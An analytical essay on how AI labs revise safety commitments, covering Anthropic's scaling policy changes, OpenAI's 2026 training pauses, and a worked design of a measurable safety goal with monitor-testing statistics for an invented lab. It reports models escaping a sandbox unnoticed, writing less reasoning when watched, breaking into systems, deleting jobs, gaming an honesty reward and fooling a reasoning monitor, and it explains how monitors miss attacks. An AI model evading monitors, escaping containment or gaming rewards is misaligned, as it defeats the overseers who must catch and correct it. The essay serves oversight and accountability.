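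Sampling real use also requires that someone can recognize bad behavior in the records, and this is getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that let monitors catch a model are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. AISI asked Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards switched off, to break out of a weakly protected simulated sandbox while a monitor watched its actions but not its reasoning. The model refused in 64% of runs. When it did try, it escaped without raising an alarm 45% of the time, or in about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). Earlier models had succeeded in fewer than 15% of their attempts. Reading the model's reasoning would help, but monitoring the reasoning can change it. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

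An expiry date deals with the last step of displacement, when people stop asking whether the proxy still tracks the purpose. Each target could lapse after a year unless someone who doesn't benefit from it produces new evidence that it still works. This takes staff time and sometimes ends a useful data series. It also gives a lab an acceptable reason to drop a goal it was about to miss, though Anthropic retired its alignment goal on its own judgment without an expiry date. An expiring target should therefore stay in force until its replacement is ready.

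## When the goals are loosened

A lab can also meet all of its goals by rewriting the ones it is about to miss. Suppose it promises to pause any agent whose monitor misses more than 5% of planted attacks, and the monitor misses 4%. When the miss rate rises to 6%, the lab raises the limit to 8%, explaining that newer attacks are harder to catch. A year later the rate is 9%, and the lab raises the limit to 12%. The lab may have a reasonable explanation for each change, and it truthfully reports each year that it met its goal, but the miss rate has more than doubled.

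### How NASA got used to damaged seals

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this kind of drift the normalization of deviance. People depart from their own standard, nothing terrible happens, and they come to regard the departure as normal. Vaughan developed the idea in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of why NASA launched the shuttle Challenger in January 1986 even though its engineers knew the seals were prone to damage. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven people aboard.

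Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint in the space shuttle's booster rockets. Hot gas was never supposed to reach them, but on the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, it burned away 0.053 inches of a ring about 0.28 inches thick. Later tests indicated that a ring could lose 0.095 inches and still seal, so engineers classed erosion within that range as an acceptable risk. More damage followed, and they accepted that too. In April 1985 one ring failed to seal, and the gas reached the backup ring. NASA then placed a formal constraint on launches because of the problem, but waived it for every flight that followed.

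This happened openly. Engineers reported and analyzed the damage, and formal reviews approved the next launch. Each decision moved a little further from the original standard of no damage. Managers claimed a "safety factor of three" because a ring had eroded through only a third of its radius. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the accident, objected that the design allowed for no erosion, so any erosion meant that something had gone wrong.

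On the night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued against flying in such cold weather. Earlier, somebody would have had to prove that the launch was safe, but by then the people urging caution had to prove that it was unsafe. The presidential commission on the accident later found that O-rings had suffered damage on four of the 21 launches at 61°F or warmer, and on all three of the colder ones. The engineers didn't present that comparison that night.

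### Whether the same thing is happening at AI labs

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI labs have four conditions that led to the Challenger disaster, the Three Mile Island accident and two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. These are pressure to ship, a habit of treating past success as proof of safety, divisions between teams that keep warnings from reaching the people in charge, and oversight that loses its independence. The last seems the best supported. Labs write their own safety policies, run the tests and decide whether they have passed, much as Boeing employees did a lot of the safety analysis that the Federal Aviation Administration was supposed to oversee.

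The paper describes several limits of the analogy. Full evidence of this kind of drift exists only after a disaster, and the signs outsiders can see, such as resignations and repeated revisions of safety policies, would look the same if the labs were simply learning. An engineer can measure an eroded O-ring, but it is often unclear whether a model's odd behavior is a warning or just how the model works. Labs also employ many people who study these dangers for a living, which NASA and Boeing did not at a comparable stage.

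NASA's case also differs from the labs' because NASA departed from a design standard that engineers had good reasons for. A safety policy that a lab wrote in 2023 was partly guesswork about models nobody had built, and relaxing it where the guess was bad isn't deviance. The paper's three cases all ended in disaster, so they can't show how often organizations loosen a rule and turn out to be right. Its argument is a good reason to examine labs' revisions closely, but each revision still needs to be judged separately.

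### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has the longest record of revisions. The company published it in September 2023, before any other lab had a policy of this kind. It set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modeled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, with stricter safeguards for more capable models. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling", delay deployment, or both if it became able to build models before it could provide the safeguards for their level. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* described this commitment as perhaps the "most notable aspect" of the policy.

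The promise had a narrow escape clause from the start. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI would help to stop it. The second version, in October 2024, made the clause much broader. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. In return, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and press the US government to act.

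The rest of the policy was still quite strict. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the company to pause training a new model if it became as capable as an existing model whose security standard the company had not yet met. If no interim measure could adequately protect that existing model, Anthropic would delete its weights.

Before 2026, Anthropic also loosened several smaller requirements. Its policy originally called for dangerous-capability tests every three months. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest round three days late, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests (Anthropic, 2026). That concern is sensible, but a three-day delay doesn't clearly justify adding three months.

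In 2023 Anthropic also promised to write the measures for the fourth safety level, ASL-4, before it reached ASL-3. In March 2025 it dropped a general commitment to define each level's tests that far ahead, because dangerous capabilities don't emerge in neat groups. When it activated its ASL-3 protections in May, the policy still contained only a statement that details of the ASL-4 measures for weapons would come in a future update.

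Eight days before that activation, Anthropic narrowed what ASL-3 security had to cover. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The change extended the exclusion to all "sophisticated" insiders, a term that included anyone who had, or could request, access to the systems that process model weights. Anthropic reasoned that terrorists were more likely to get around a model's safeguards than to steal it, and that only a few employees could steal it. Both points may well be true, but Anthropic could presumably have made them a year earlier, when it was not about to declare that it had met the standard.

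### What replaced the promise

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The first group includes the ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, so Anthropic still has to maintain classifiers, access controls, bounties for people who defeat its safeguards, and a number of security controls. Security strong enough to stop theft by most governments moved to the second group and is now a recommendation.

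Anthropic replaced the pause with the Frontier Safety Roadmap and a Risk Report every three to six months. The reports must explain why the company thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. If the company goes ahead largely because rivals' models are already dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. One is when it has, or will soon have, a model that can automate or greatly speed up AI research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The other is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, and Anthropic can't yet make an equally strong one.

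Neither condition is likely to be met often. The first would rarely apply because the leading labs are close together, and the second fails if a single competitor is careless. Suppose five rivals have such models and each is 80% likely to be careful enough. If their chances are independent, all five will be careful only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 33%), and Anthropic would also need strong evidence that they were. Anthropic therefore has no duty to stop in the situation that worries people most, a close race with at least one reckless competitor.

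Anthropic has amended the policy four times since. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the changes have gone in both directions:

- On April 2, Anthropic added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases to make its models safer. It had always been free to do so, so this committed it to nothing new.
- On April 29, it gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. This was a real gain.
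- On May 26, it redefined the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A weapon now counts if it could do about as much harm as COVID-19, instead of far more. But the model must be able to replace a world-leading specialist, where before it only had to help significantly.
- On July 8, it stopped requiring that all staff with regular clearance see unredacted Risk Reports, and set a minimum of 200 employees. It also committed to disclosing each redaction in the public version, which it was already doing.

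### Why Anthropic dropped it

The fullest defense of the rewrite is Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of such policies, joined Anthropic in January 2025, and led the rewrite. The post gives his personal view, not Anthropic's.

Karnofsky's best-known argument is that rivals would not match a pause. If Anthropic stopped for a year and nobody else did, the least careful developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose much of its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Karnofsky thinks some companies close behind would see a pause as an opportunity, and that the pause would probably help them raise money and recruit. A company that looks likely to win is also more persuasive when it proposes that everyone slow down.

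Some of the safeguards were also out of reach. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years. The old policy implied that it would then need to protect its weights from state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do that in time without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting its models so heavily that the effect would be similar. The research organization RAND considers the highest level of security, its Level 5, "currently not possible" and expects it to need government help. (The old policy's stated minimum corresponded roughly to Level 4, so RAND's judgment supports this argument less directly than it first appears to.)

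One argument for loosening the pause commitment is that it made Anthropic's risk assessments less trustworthy. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced the company to stop or slow down, at enormous cost. Karnofsky reports feeling "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that safeguards were on track, but doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. A lab can more easily be honest about its risks if it only has to describe them and isn't penalized for what it finds.

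Karnofsky adds that the evidence usually falls in a "grey zone". Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused on such evidence would look alarmist, and might find it harder to get attention when the evidence improved.

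Anthropic could have kept the promise and used its escape clause at the last possible moment. Karnofsky thought that moment might come soon, and that waiting for it would teach other labs that they could scrap a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. It seemed better to change the policy early and explain why, which also let staff work toward goals they could reach. The old policy had pushed Anthropic to make its safeguards much harder to get around, which was ambitious but possible. But the ASL-4 goals were so far off that the choice seemed to be between projects unlikely to succeed and ordinary incremental work.

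### What the critics say

Williams and Freund first reacted badly to the rewrite and became more positive as they studied it. They agree that the competitive problem is real, and they prefer a company that admits its limits to one that leaves in place a promise it won't keep. They also point out that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and now reports on some models that it uses only internally.

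Their main concern is that Anthropic has become more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking the old promise would have attracted attention from the public and perhaps regulators. Anthropic will attract much less attention if it admits to a high risk in a Risk Report and justifies going ahead. They also note that under the old policy Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals didn't keep up, but now it begins with weaker ones and strengthens them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

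Some critics were less worried than others because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. That isn't very reassuring, since many people had taken the promise seriously. Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls Anthropic employees describing the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. Karnofsky accepts that the policy easily gave this impression and that Anthropic was responsible for it.

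The argument about pressure on risk assessments has a weakness too. The pressure existed because the company that would have to pause also decided whether its model had crossed the line. Anthropic responded by removing the consequences of crossing it. It could instead have kept some of them and given the decision to someone else, such as an outside evaluator with access to its tests. Karnofsky explains that outside review was still experimental and that suitable reviewers were hard to find. That was a fair objection in February, but it is less persuasive now that embedded evaluators have started work at Anthropic.

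Williams and Freund also feared that other labs would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies. By July, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described a general retreat. Anthropic's rewrite can't fully explain it, because six months before the rewrite, xAI had already weakened its promise to notify law enforcement.

On November 18, 2026, signers of a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), they accuse the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers cite the February rewrite. The signers range from safety researchers to people who want AI to go faster, and include the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist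 Steven Pinker. They probably don't agree on what a safe company would do, so the statement is better evidence of distrust than of any particular fault.

Dario Amodei had already answered similar criticism from Nathan Calvin with the "race to the top" argument and a list of costly decisions, including the delay of Mythos. That delay is the most relevant here because it came after the rewrite, which suggests that Anthropic will still slow down without a promise that forces it to. But the critics also complain that Anthropic is now less predictable. Under the old policy, outsiders could name a condition that was supposed to stop Anthropic, but now they have to rely on its leaders' judgment each time.

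### Clauses that depend on rivals

Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has also allowed the company to adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

| Policy | What has to happen | What the lab may do | What it has to do in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | An extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a catastrophe | Loosen its restrictions | Consult governments and make its case publicly where possible |
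| Anthropic, 2024 | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and lobby the US government |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | Adjust its requirements | Confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it adds little risk of severe harm, and stay more protective |
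| Anthropic, 2026 | Nothing | Leave the stronger safeguards as recommendations | Explain the risks, with board and Trust approval if rivals are a major reason |

OpenAI's clause is the better drafted of the two that were in force in 2025. It depends on a rival's release, which everyone can see, while the other can apply when a rival is "about to" pass a threshold, which a lab can nearly always persuade itself is true. OpenAI also has to announce any adjustment. However, it judges for itself whether it has met all four conditions, and being "more protective" than a lab with almost no safeguards requires little.

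These clauses are more dangerous when several labs have them. If one careless lab releases a high-risk model, every lab with such a clause may weaken its safeguards, and each can then cite the others as further proof that the risks have changed. A lab could limit this by committing to minimum safeguards that it will keep whatever its rivals do, as Anthropic did in 2026 with its ASL-3 protections.

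### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused work several times in 2026, which is evidence of what a lab does when no firm promise compels it. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), in July the company suspended internal access to a model trained for long tasks after the model failed in ways its tests had missed. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running its leading models in research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then restored the jobs one by one as it secured them.

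In August OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that the company's upcoming Astra model might reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer. The pause wasn't entirely voluntary, since the framework already required safeguards during the development of a Critical model.

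Anthropic responded that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehavior that might call for such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In the same month, though, Anthropic raised its rating for the risk from misaligned models because of recent cybersecurity incidents.

The pause from September 20 to October 1 is a better test. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, its November account, the company reports that its frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI paused its most valuable work during a close race, strengthened its safeguards, and remained one of the leading labs, which counts against the idea that any unilateral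 pause is ruinous.

But OpenAI stopped because something had already gone wrong. A pause commitment is supposed to stop a lab earlier, when a model becomes capable of serious harm and the safeguards aren't ready. OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop, since a model loose on the internet is a legal and commercial danger to its developer. And the pause lasted eleven days, while Karnofsky thought strong security might require years. The episode shows that a lab will accept a short pause after a visible failure, but it's weak evidence that labs would accept a long one over an ambiguous test result.

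OpenAI alone also decided when the pause would end, so it could have restarted after two days without breaking a promise. It has since made one small part of this more predictable. When its monitors send a top-priority alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, the new procedures call for pausing the run immediately, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Such a pause may last only a few hours, so staff have much less reason to explain the alert away.

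### A test for revisions

Labs should revise their safety policies, and an outsider shouldn't assume that every looser version is a betrayal. Four questions help to separate learning from dilution:

1. Did the lab announce the change before the goal came due?
2. Did new evidence about safety justify it?
3. Did the lab log the old wording, the new wording and the reason?
4. Did it add a safeguard that does the same job as the one it removed?

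The second question draws on a suggestion by Barkett and colleagues that revisions will follow new safety information if a lab is learning, and competitive events if it is drifting. Anthropic would reply that competitors' behavior affects which policy is safest. That can be true, but nearly every lab can say it at nearly any time, so a change justified by competition needs a stronger replacement than a change justified by a test result.

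Applied to four of Anthropic's changes, the test gives mixed results:

| Change | Before it was due? | New evidence? | Logged? | Equal safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests every six months instead of three (2024) | No, only after a round of tests had finished late | Some, on rushed tests | Yes | No |
| Sophisticated insiders excluded (2025) | Yes, by eight days | No, a new argument | Yes | No |
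| Pause commitment dropped (2026) | Apparently | Some, on how the policy worked | Mostly | No |
| Fewer staff see unredacted reports (2026) | Yes | No, a concern about secrecy | Yes | No |

Anthropic does very well on logging. It even published its own failure to meet the three-month deadline, which an outsider might never have discovered. Its log is a little less complete for the February rewrite, because it links to marked-up comparisons for several minor amendments but not for this one.

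The timing of the rewrite is harder to judge. Anthropic had not declared that any model had crossed a threshold that would force a pause, and Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for a year. But two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had acknowledged that it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had reached the junior-researcher threshold. Reaching it would have required Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels. The rewrite removed the threshold and that requirement, though Anthropic had already published a similar report voluntarily.

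All four changes fail the last question. The Roadmap and the Risk Reports give outsiders more information than they had before, but they can't stop a training run, as the pause commitment was meant to. Anthropic seems to have learned something about how its policy worked and weakened the policy at the same time.

Anthropic could have replaced its original commitment with a less drastic one. It could have promised to stop training for 30 days when a model crosses a high threshold, or when an outside evaluator can't rule out that it has, while the evaluator and the Trust examine the safeguards. The company could then continue over their objections, but only after publishing them. OpenAI's two pauses in the summer and fall of 2026 suggest that a leading lab can manage this. A fixed 30-day pause would also put far less pressure on the people assessing the risk than one that might last for years.

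## A worked example: from "safe superintelligence" to one enforceable goal

Larch is an invented lab whose entire mandate is to build "safe superintelligence". Its AI agents carry out about 4 million internal tasks a quarter, such as fixing code and running experiments. All its figures are invented too, but the statistics would work the same way for a real lab.

### Choosing one part of the mandate

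Larch's safety staff draft a narrow interpretation of "safe", under which AI agents used inside the lab take no serious unauthorized action. The board adopts and publishes this interpretation, and trustees who own no stock approve it. Larch starts with these agents because it can observe them now, before it has built a superintelligence to observe.

The reading leaves out most of what people fear. It doesn't cover customers who use Larch's models to write malware, thieves who steal the weights, or a government that uses an obedient system to dominate its neighbors. It also doesn't cover an agent that deliberately does bad safety research, since that requires no special permission. Larch should print this list next to the goal.

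An unauthorized action is serious if an agent does, or tries to do, any of these things without permission:

- enter or change a computer system outside Larch
- switch off or evade a monitor or log
- copy model weights or passwords
- destroy work that staff need more than a day to restore

The definition doesn't depend on what the agent believed, because a lab can argue about motives for months but can establish fairly quickly whether an agent uploaded a malicious package to a public website. Anthropic first attributed Claude's break-ins during cybersecurity exercises mainly to operational failures, because the models kept saying they were in a simulation. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased toward that belief, and it regretted making strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

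"Task" needs a definition too. If Larch counted every step of a job as a task, splitting each job into ten steps would cut the rate of serious actions by 90% without changing anything the agents did. Larch therefore counts each instruction from a person as one task, including everything other agents do to help carry it out.

### The tolerance and the evidence for it

The board sets a tolerance of one serious unauthorized action per million tasks. It also caps the agents at 4 million tasks a quarter, so that the total risk can't grow without a new decision. Together, these limits allow 16 serious unauthorized actions a year. If one in a thousand of them led to a catastrophe, Larch would be accepting a 1.6% chance of catastrophe every year. The tolerance is defensible only if Larch can nearly always undo the damage.

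By the rule of three, 3 million tasks without a serious action would support this limit if Larch noticed every such action. Suppose its monitoring catches only 95% of them:

tasks needed = 3 / (0.95 × 1/1,000,000) ≈ 3.2 million

Larch can do that in a quarter. A limit of one in 100 million would be more comfortable, but showing that it was met would take about 320 million tasks without a detection, or 20 years at Larch's pace.

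The 95% has to apply to all tasks, not just the ones the monitor reads. Anthropic's monitoring sampled some of its internal traffic at only 0.2%, and the cyber incidents behind its higher risk rating occurred in that traffic, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. If a serious action appeared in only one exchange, a monitor that read 0.2% of exchanges and caught 95% of what it read would catch about one such action in 500. Larch would then need about 1.6 billion clean tasks.

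### Testing the monitor with planted cases

Larch shouldn't assume the 95% either. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), real monitoring systems at leading labs caught many harmful actions but were "of variable quality". Larch can test its own by planting fake records of serious actions among the real ones and counting how many its staff catch. A system that catches exactly 95% of cases would catch n in a row with probability 0.95ⁿ:

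0.95⁵⁸ ≈ 0.051

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

Showing 95% detection with 95% confidence therefore requires planting 59 cases and catching all of them. Nuclear engineers use the same arithmetic. *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017) lists 59 samples for this standard and 299 for a 99% standard with the same confidence.

The published tests are much smaller. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that it had placed five transcripts from an internal exercise in a day's traffic, and that the second stage of its monitoring flagged four of them for researchers. That result shows only that the detection rate is at least about 34%, with 95% confidence. Anthropic later searched 481 million transcripts and found all four of the break-ins it already knew about, which raises that lower bound to only about 47% at the same confidence level.

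A case should count as caught only if a person who doesn't know it is fake treats it as real. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives. Anthropic also regularly updates its monitoring filters without rechecking how much they catch, so Larch should spread its cases across the quarter, about one every day and a half.

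Regularly planting test cases would also reveal a monitor that had stopped working. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one such failure, which lasted eleven months. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the record of their warnings, so the absence of warnings was not evidence that the chats were safe. A few planted cases would probably have exposed the problem within days.

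Even a monitor that catches 99% of cases will fail this test about 45% of the time by missing at least one of the 59. Larch could instead plant 93 cases and allow one miss, which supports the same claim and fails that monitor only 24% of the time. But Larch has to choose the test in advance and publish every attempt, because a monitor that catches exactly 95% of cases has about a 39% chance of passing the 59-case test at least once in ten tries. Pál and Makai's *Statistical considerations on safety analysis* criticizes the nuclear version because repeating the exercise can quite easily give a worse result, so Larch shouldn't rely on one good quarter.

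### Where the arithmetic could be wrong

These calculations assume that tasks are independent and that planted cases resemble real ones, but probably neither is quite true. Anthropic's four incidents involved seven runs, four of which were runs of the same exercise against the same target. One outside partner had built all the exercises, and a configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet. Millions of incident-free tasks without that mistake would have revealed little about what Claude would do when someone made it.

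A monitor can also miss every attack of one kind and still catch 95% of planted cases, if that kind makes up only 5% of them. If all real attacks are of that kind, the monitor will catch none. Larch would need 59 planted cases for each of its four kinds of serious action, 236 in total, to support a claim of 95% detection for each kind.

The agent's failure may also cause the monitor to fail. Anthropic found that its new monitors, which read models' reasoning, would have missed the incident it considered most worrying. The model had reasoned that its environment was simulated, and the monitor accepted that reasoning.

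Even if the assumptions hold, Larch would need 72 planted cases and 3.9 million tasks to have 95% confidence in both results together.

### The goal in full

Larch's published goal has all seven parts of a complete goal, plus an outside checker:

> Each quarter from April 2027, Larch will show that AI agents used inside the company take fewer than one serious unauthorized action per million tasks. In the last quarter of 2026, our agents completed 4 million tasks and we found two such actions. We will meet this goal if our agents complete at least 3.2 million tasks, nobody finds a serious unauthorized action by any means, and our staff catch all 59 cases that an outside checker plants. This assumes that tasks are independent and that planted cases resemble real ones. If our agents complete too few tasks, we may add the next quarter's tasks before judging the result. The only other exception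 is that we will not count actions the checker approved in writing beforehand as part of an exercise. If somebody later finds a serious action from an earlier quarter, we will correct that quarter's result. The head of computing, named below, owns this goal and can shut down any agent. Our trustees choose the checker and pay it from a fund we can't withdraw. The checker can take any record directly from our servers and will publish the result within 30 days of the end of the quarter. If either side ends the arrangement, both will publish their reasons. Within 24 hours of learning of a miss, we will remove passwords and outside network access from every agent of the type involved, or from all agents if we missed a planted case. We will restore them once the checker confirms a fix and our staff catch 59 new cases. Any change to this goal needs the trustees' approval and 90 days' notice, and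 will not apply to past actions.

The rule about late discoveries matters because such discoveries are common. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of U.S. Rep. Casar points out that an April 2026 incident went undetected for about three months, and that the company began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. In August, Anthropic found another incident, which dated from January.

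Naming an executive would also set Larch apart. Stelling and colleagues gave the median company zero for having a dedicated executive risk officer.

A safe lab could often miss this goal. Even if Larch's agents were ten times safer than the limit and its monitoring caught 99% of cases, Larch would pass in less than 40% of quarters. A miss therefore means Larch couldn't show its agents were safe enough, not that they were dangerous. For that reason, the penalty restricts the agents' access without shutting them down.

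### What the number would miss

Larch pairs the goal with a measure that should get worse if anyone games the goal. Staff keep a register of all unauthorized actions, however minor, and record how they found each one. The measure is the share they first found other than through the monitor, such as from a colleague's complaint or damage to a system. At Anthropic, for example, an agent that the monitoring didn't cover deleted a large number of computing jobs, and the company learned of it only because the jobs were gone.

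The goal also needs a review that relies on judgment, because an agent can behave in a worrying way without breaking a rule. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed a model in training writing notes to "the reviewer", even on tasks where nobody had mentioned one. The model also added excessive caveats to exploit a reward for honesty. A count of unauthorized actions would presumably have stayed at zero, but Anthropic discarded three days of training to remove the behavior.

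Each quarter, two senior researchers and someone from the checker read 100 randomly chosen transcripts and a sample of the alarms that staff dismissed. They ask whether any agent did something that would be dangerous if it had more access. Each writes down an opinion before hearing the others', and the group sends the board a written answer instead of a score. Any one of the three can restrict a type of agent for 30 days.

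### Three ways it could fail

Suppose the checker runs short of time and starts reusing old planted cases with the names changed. Larch's engineers tune the monitor to them, and staff catch 59 out of 59 for four quarters in a row. In the register, however, the actions first found by another route rise from 1 in 40 to 6 in 40. If the monitor really caught 95% of such actions, six or more would happen only about 1% of the time. (Minor actions may be harder to spot, so this is a reason to investigate and not proof.)

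The checker can then run last year's monitor on this year's cases. If that monitor missed eight of the old cases but catches all the new ones, the new cases are easier. The choice of cases can make a large difference. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged 96% of the examples in one set and 72% in another.

Suppose an agent deletes a colleague's results and staff need 30 hours to restore them. A manager argues that "serious" was always meant for lasting damage, and proposes raising the limit from one day to three. The incident still counts as a miss because changes don't apply to past actions. But if the trustees accept the new limit, Larch could report no serious actions the following year, even if three would have counted under the old wording.

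The dates in the change log would show that the proposal came after the incident, so the proposal would fail the first question in the test for revisions. The register would still list how long each repair took, so the checker could recount the year under the old wording. Larch should publish both counts for at least four quarters after any change.

In the third failure, Larch sends the checker records of 3.3 million tasks, and all of them look fine. The records leave out a group of computers used for evaluations, which keeps its logs in a different format. The servers that run the models show 4.1 million tasks, so about a fifth are missing. If the checker has planted a case on the evaluation computers, the monitor won't raise an alarm, and the results will show a miss.

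This can happen even if nobody is hiding anything. Anthropic's first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, overlooked a set from runs that turned out to have internet access. Staff found that set, which contained the fourth incident, while gathering files for METR. If METR had received only the transcripts from the first scan, it would have had no reason to ask about the rest.

An outside checker can also lose its independence while keeping its access. METR's pilot with four labs, described in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), let companies withdraw silently and redact their own information. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it acknowledges that needing good relationships with the companies affected its judgment calls. Its later agreement to investigate Anthropic's incidents is stronger,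 since it covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. But the agreement ends after eight weeks unless both sides agree to extend it.

### A checklist for any lab's safety goal

1. What would count as a miss, and could an outsider recognize one?
2. What does the lab count, out of what total, and can it change either by redefining a word?
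3. What share of failures would the lab notice, and how has it tested that?
4. When is the goal due, and which executive can make it happen?
5. What happens after a miss, and can the lab decide at the time not to do it?
6. Who chose and pays the checker, and can the checker take records without asking?
7. Which other published number would get worse if the lab gamed this one?
8. Did the lab last change the wording before or after bad news?
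9. Which parts of the mandate does the goal leave out?

The published goal closest to Larch's is probably one in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap. By January 1, 2027, Anthropic aims to move toward an "eyes on everything" state, with comprehensive central records of its critical AI development activities and AI that analyzes them for signs of trouble. The goal has a date and a sensible purpose, but almost any progress would count as moving "toward" that state, and Anthropic decides which activities are critical. Like the other Roadmap goals, it has no owner or penalty. It also has no outside checker. Anthropic could fix much of this by promising that its records will cover 99% of agent tasks by that date and letting METR check the figure against Anthropic's server logs.
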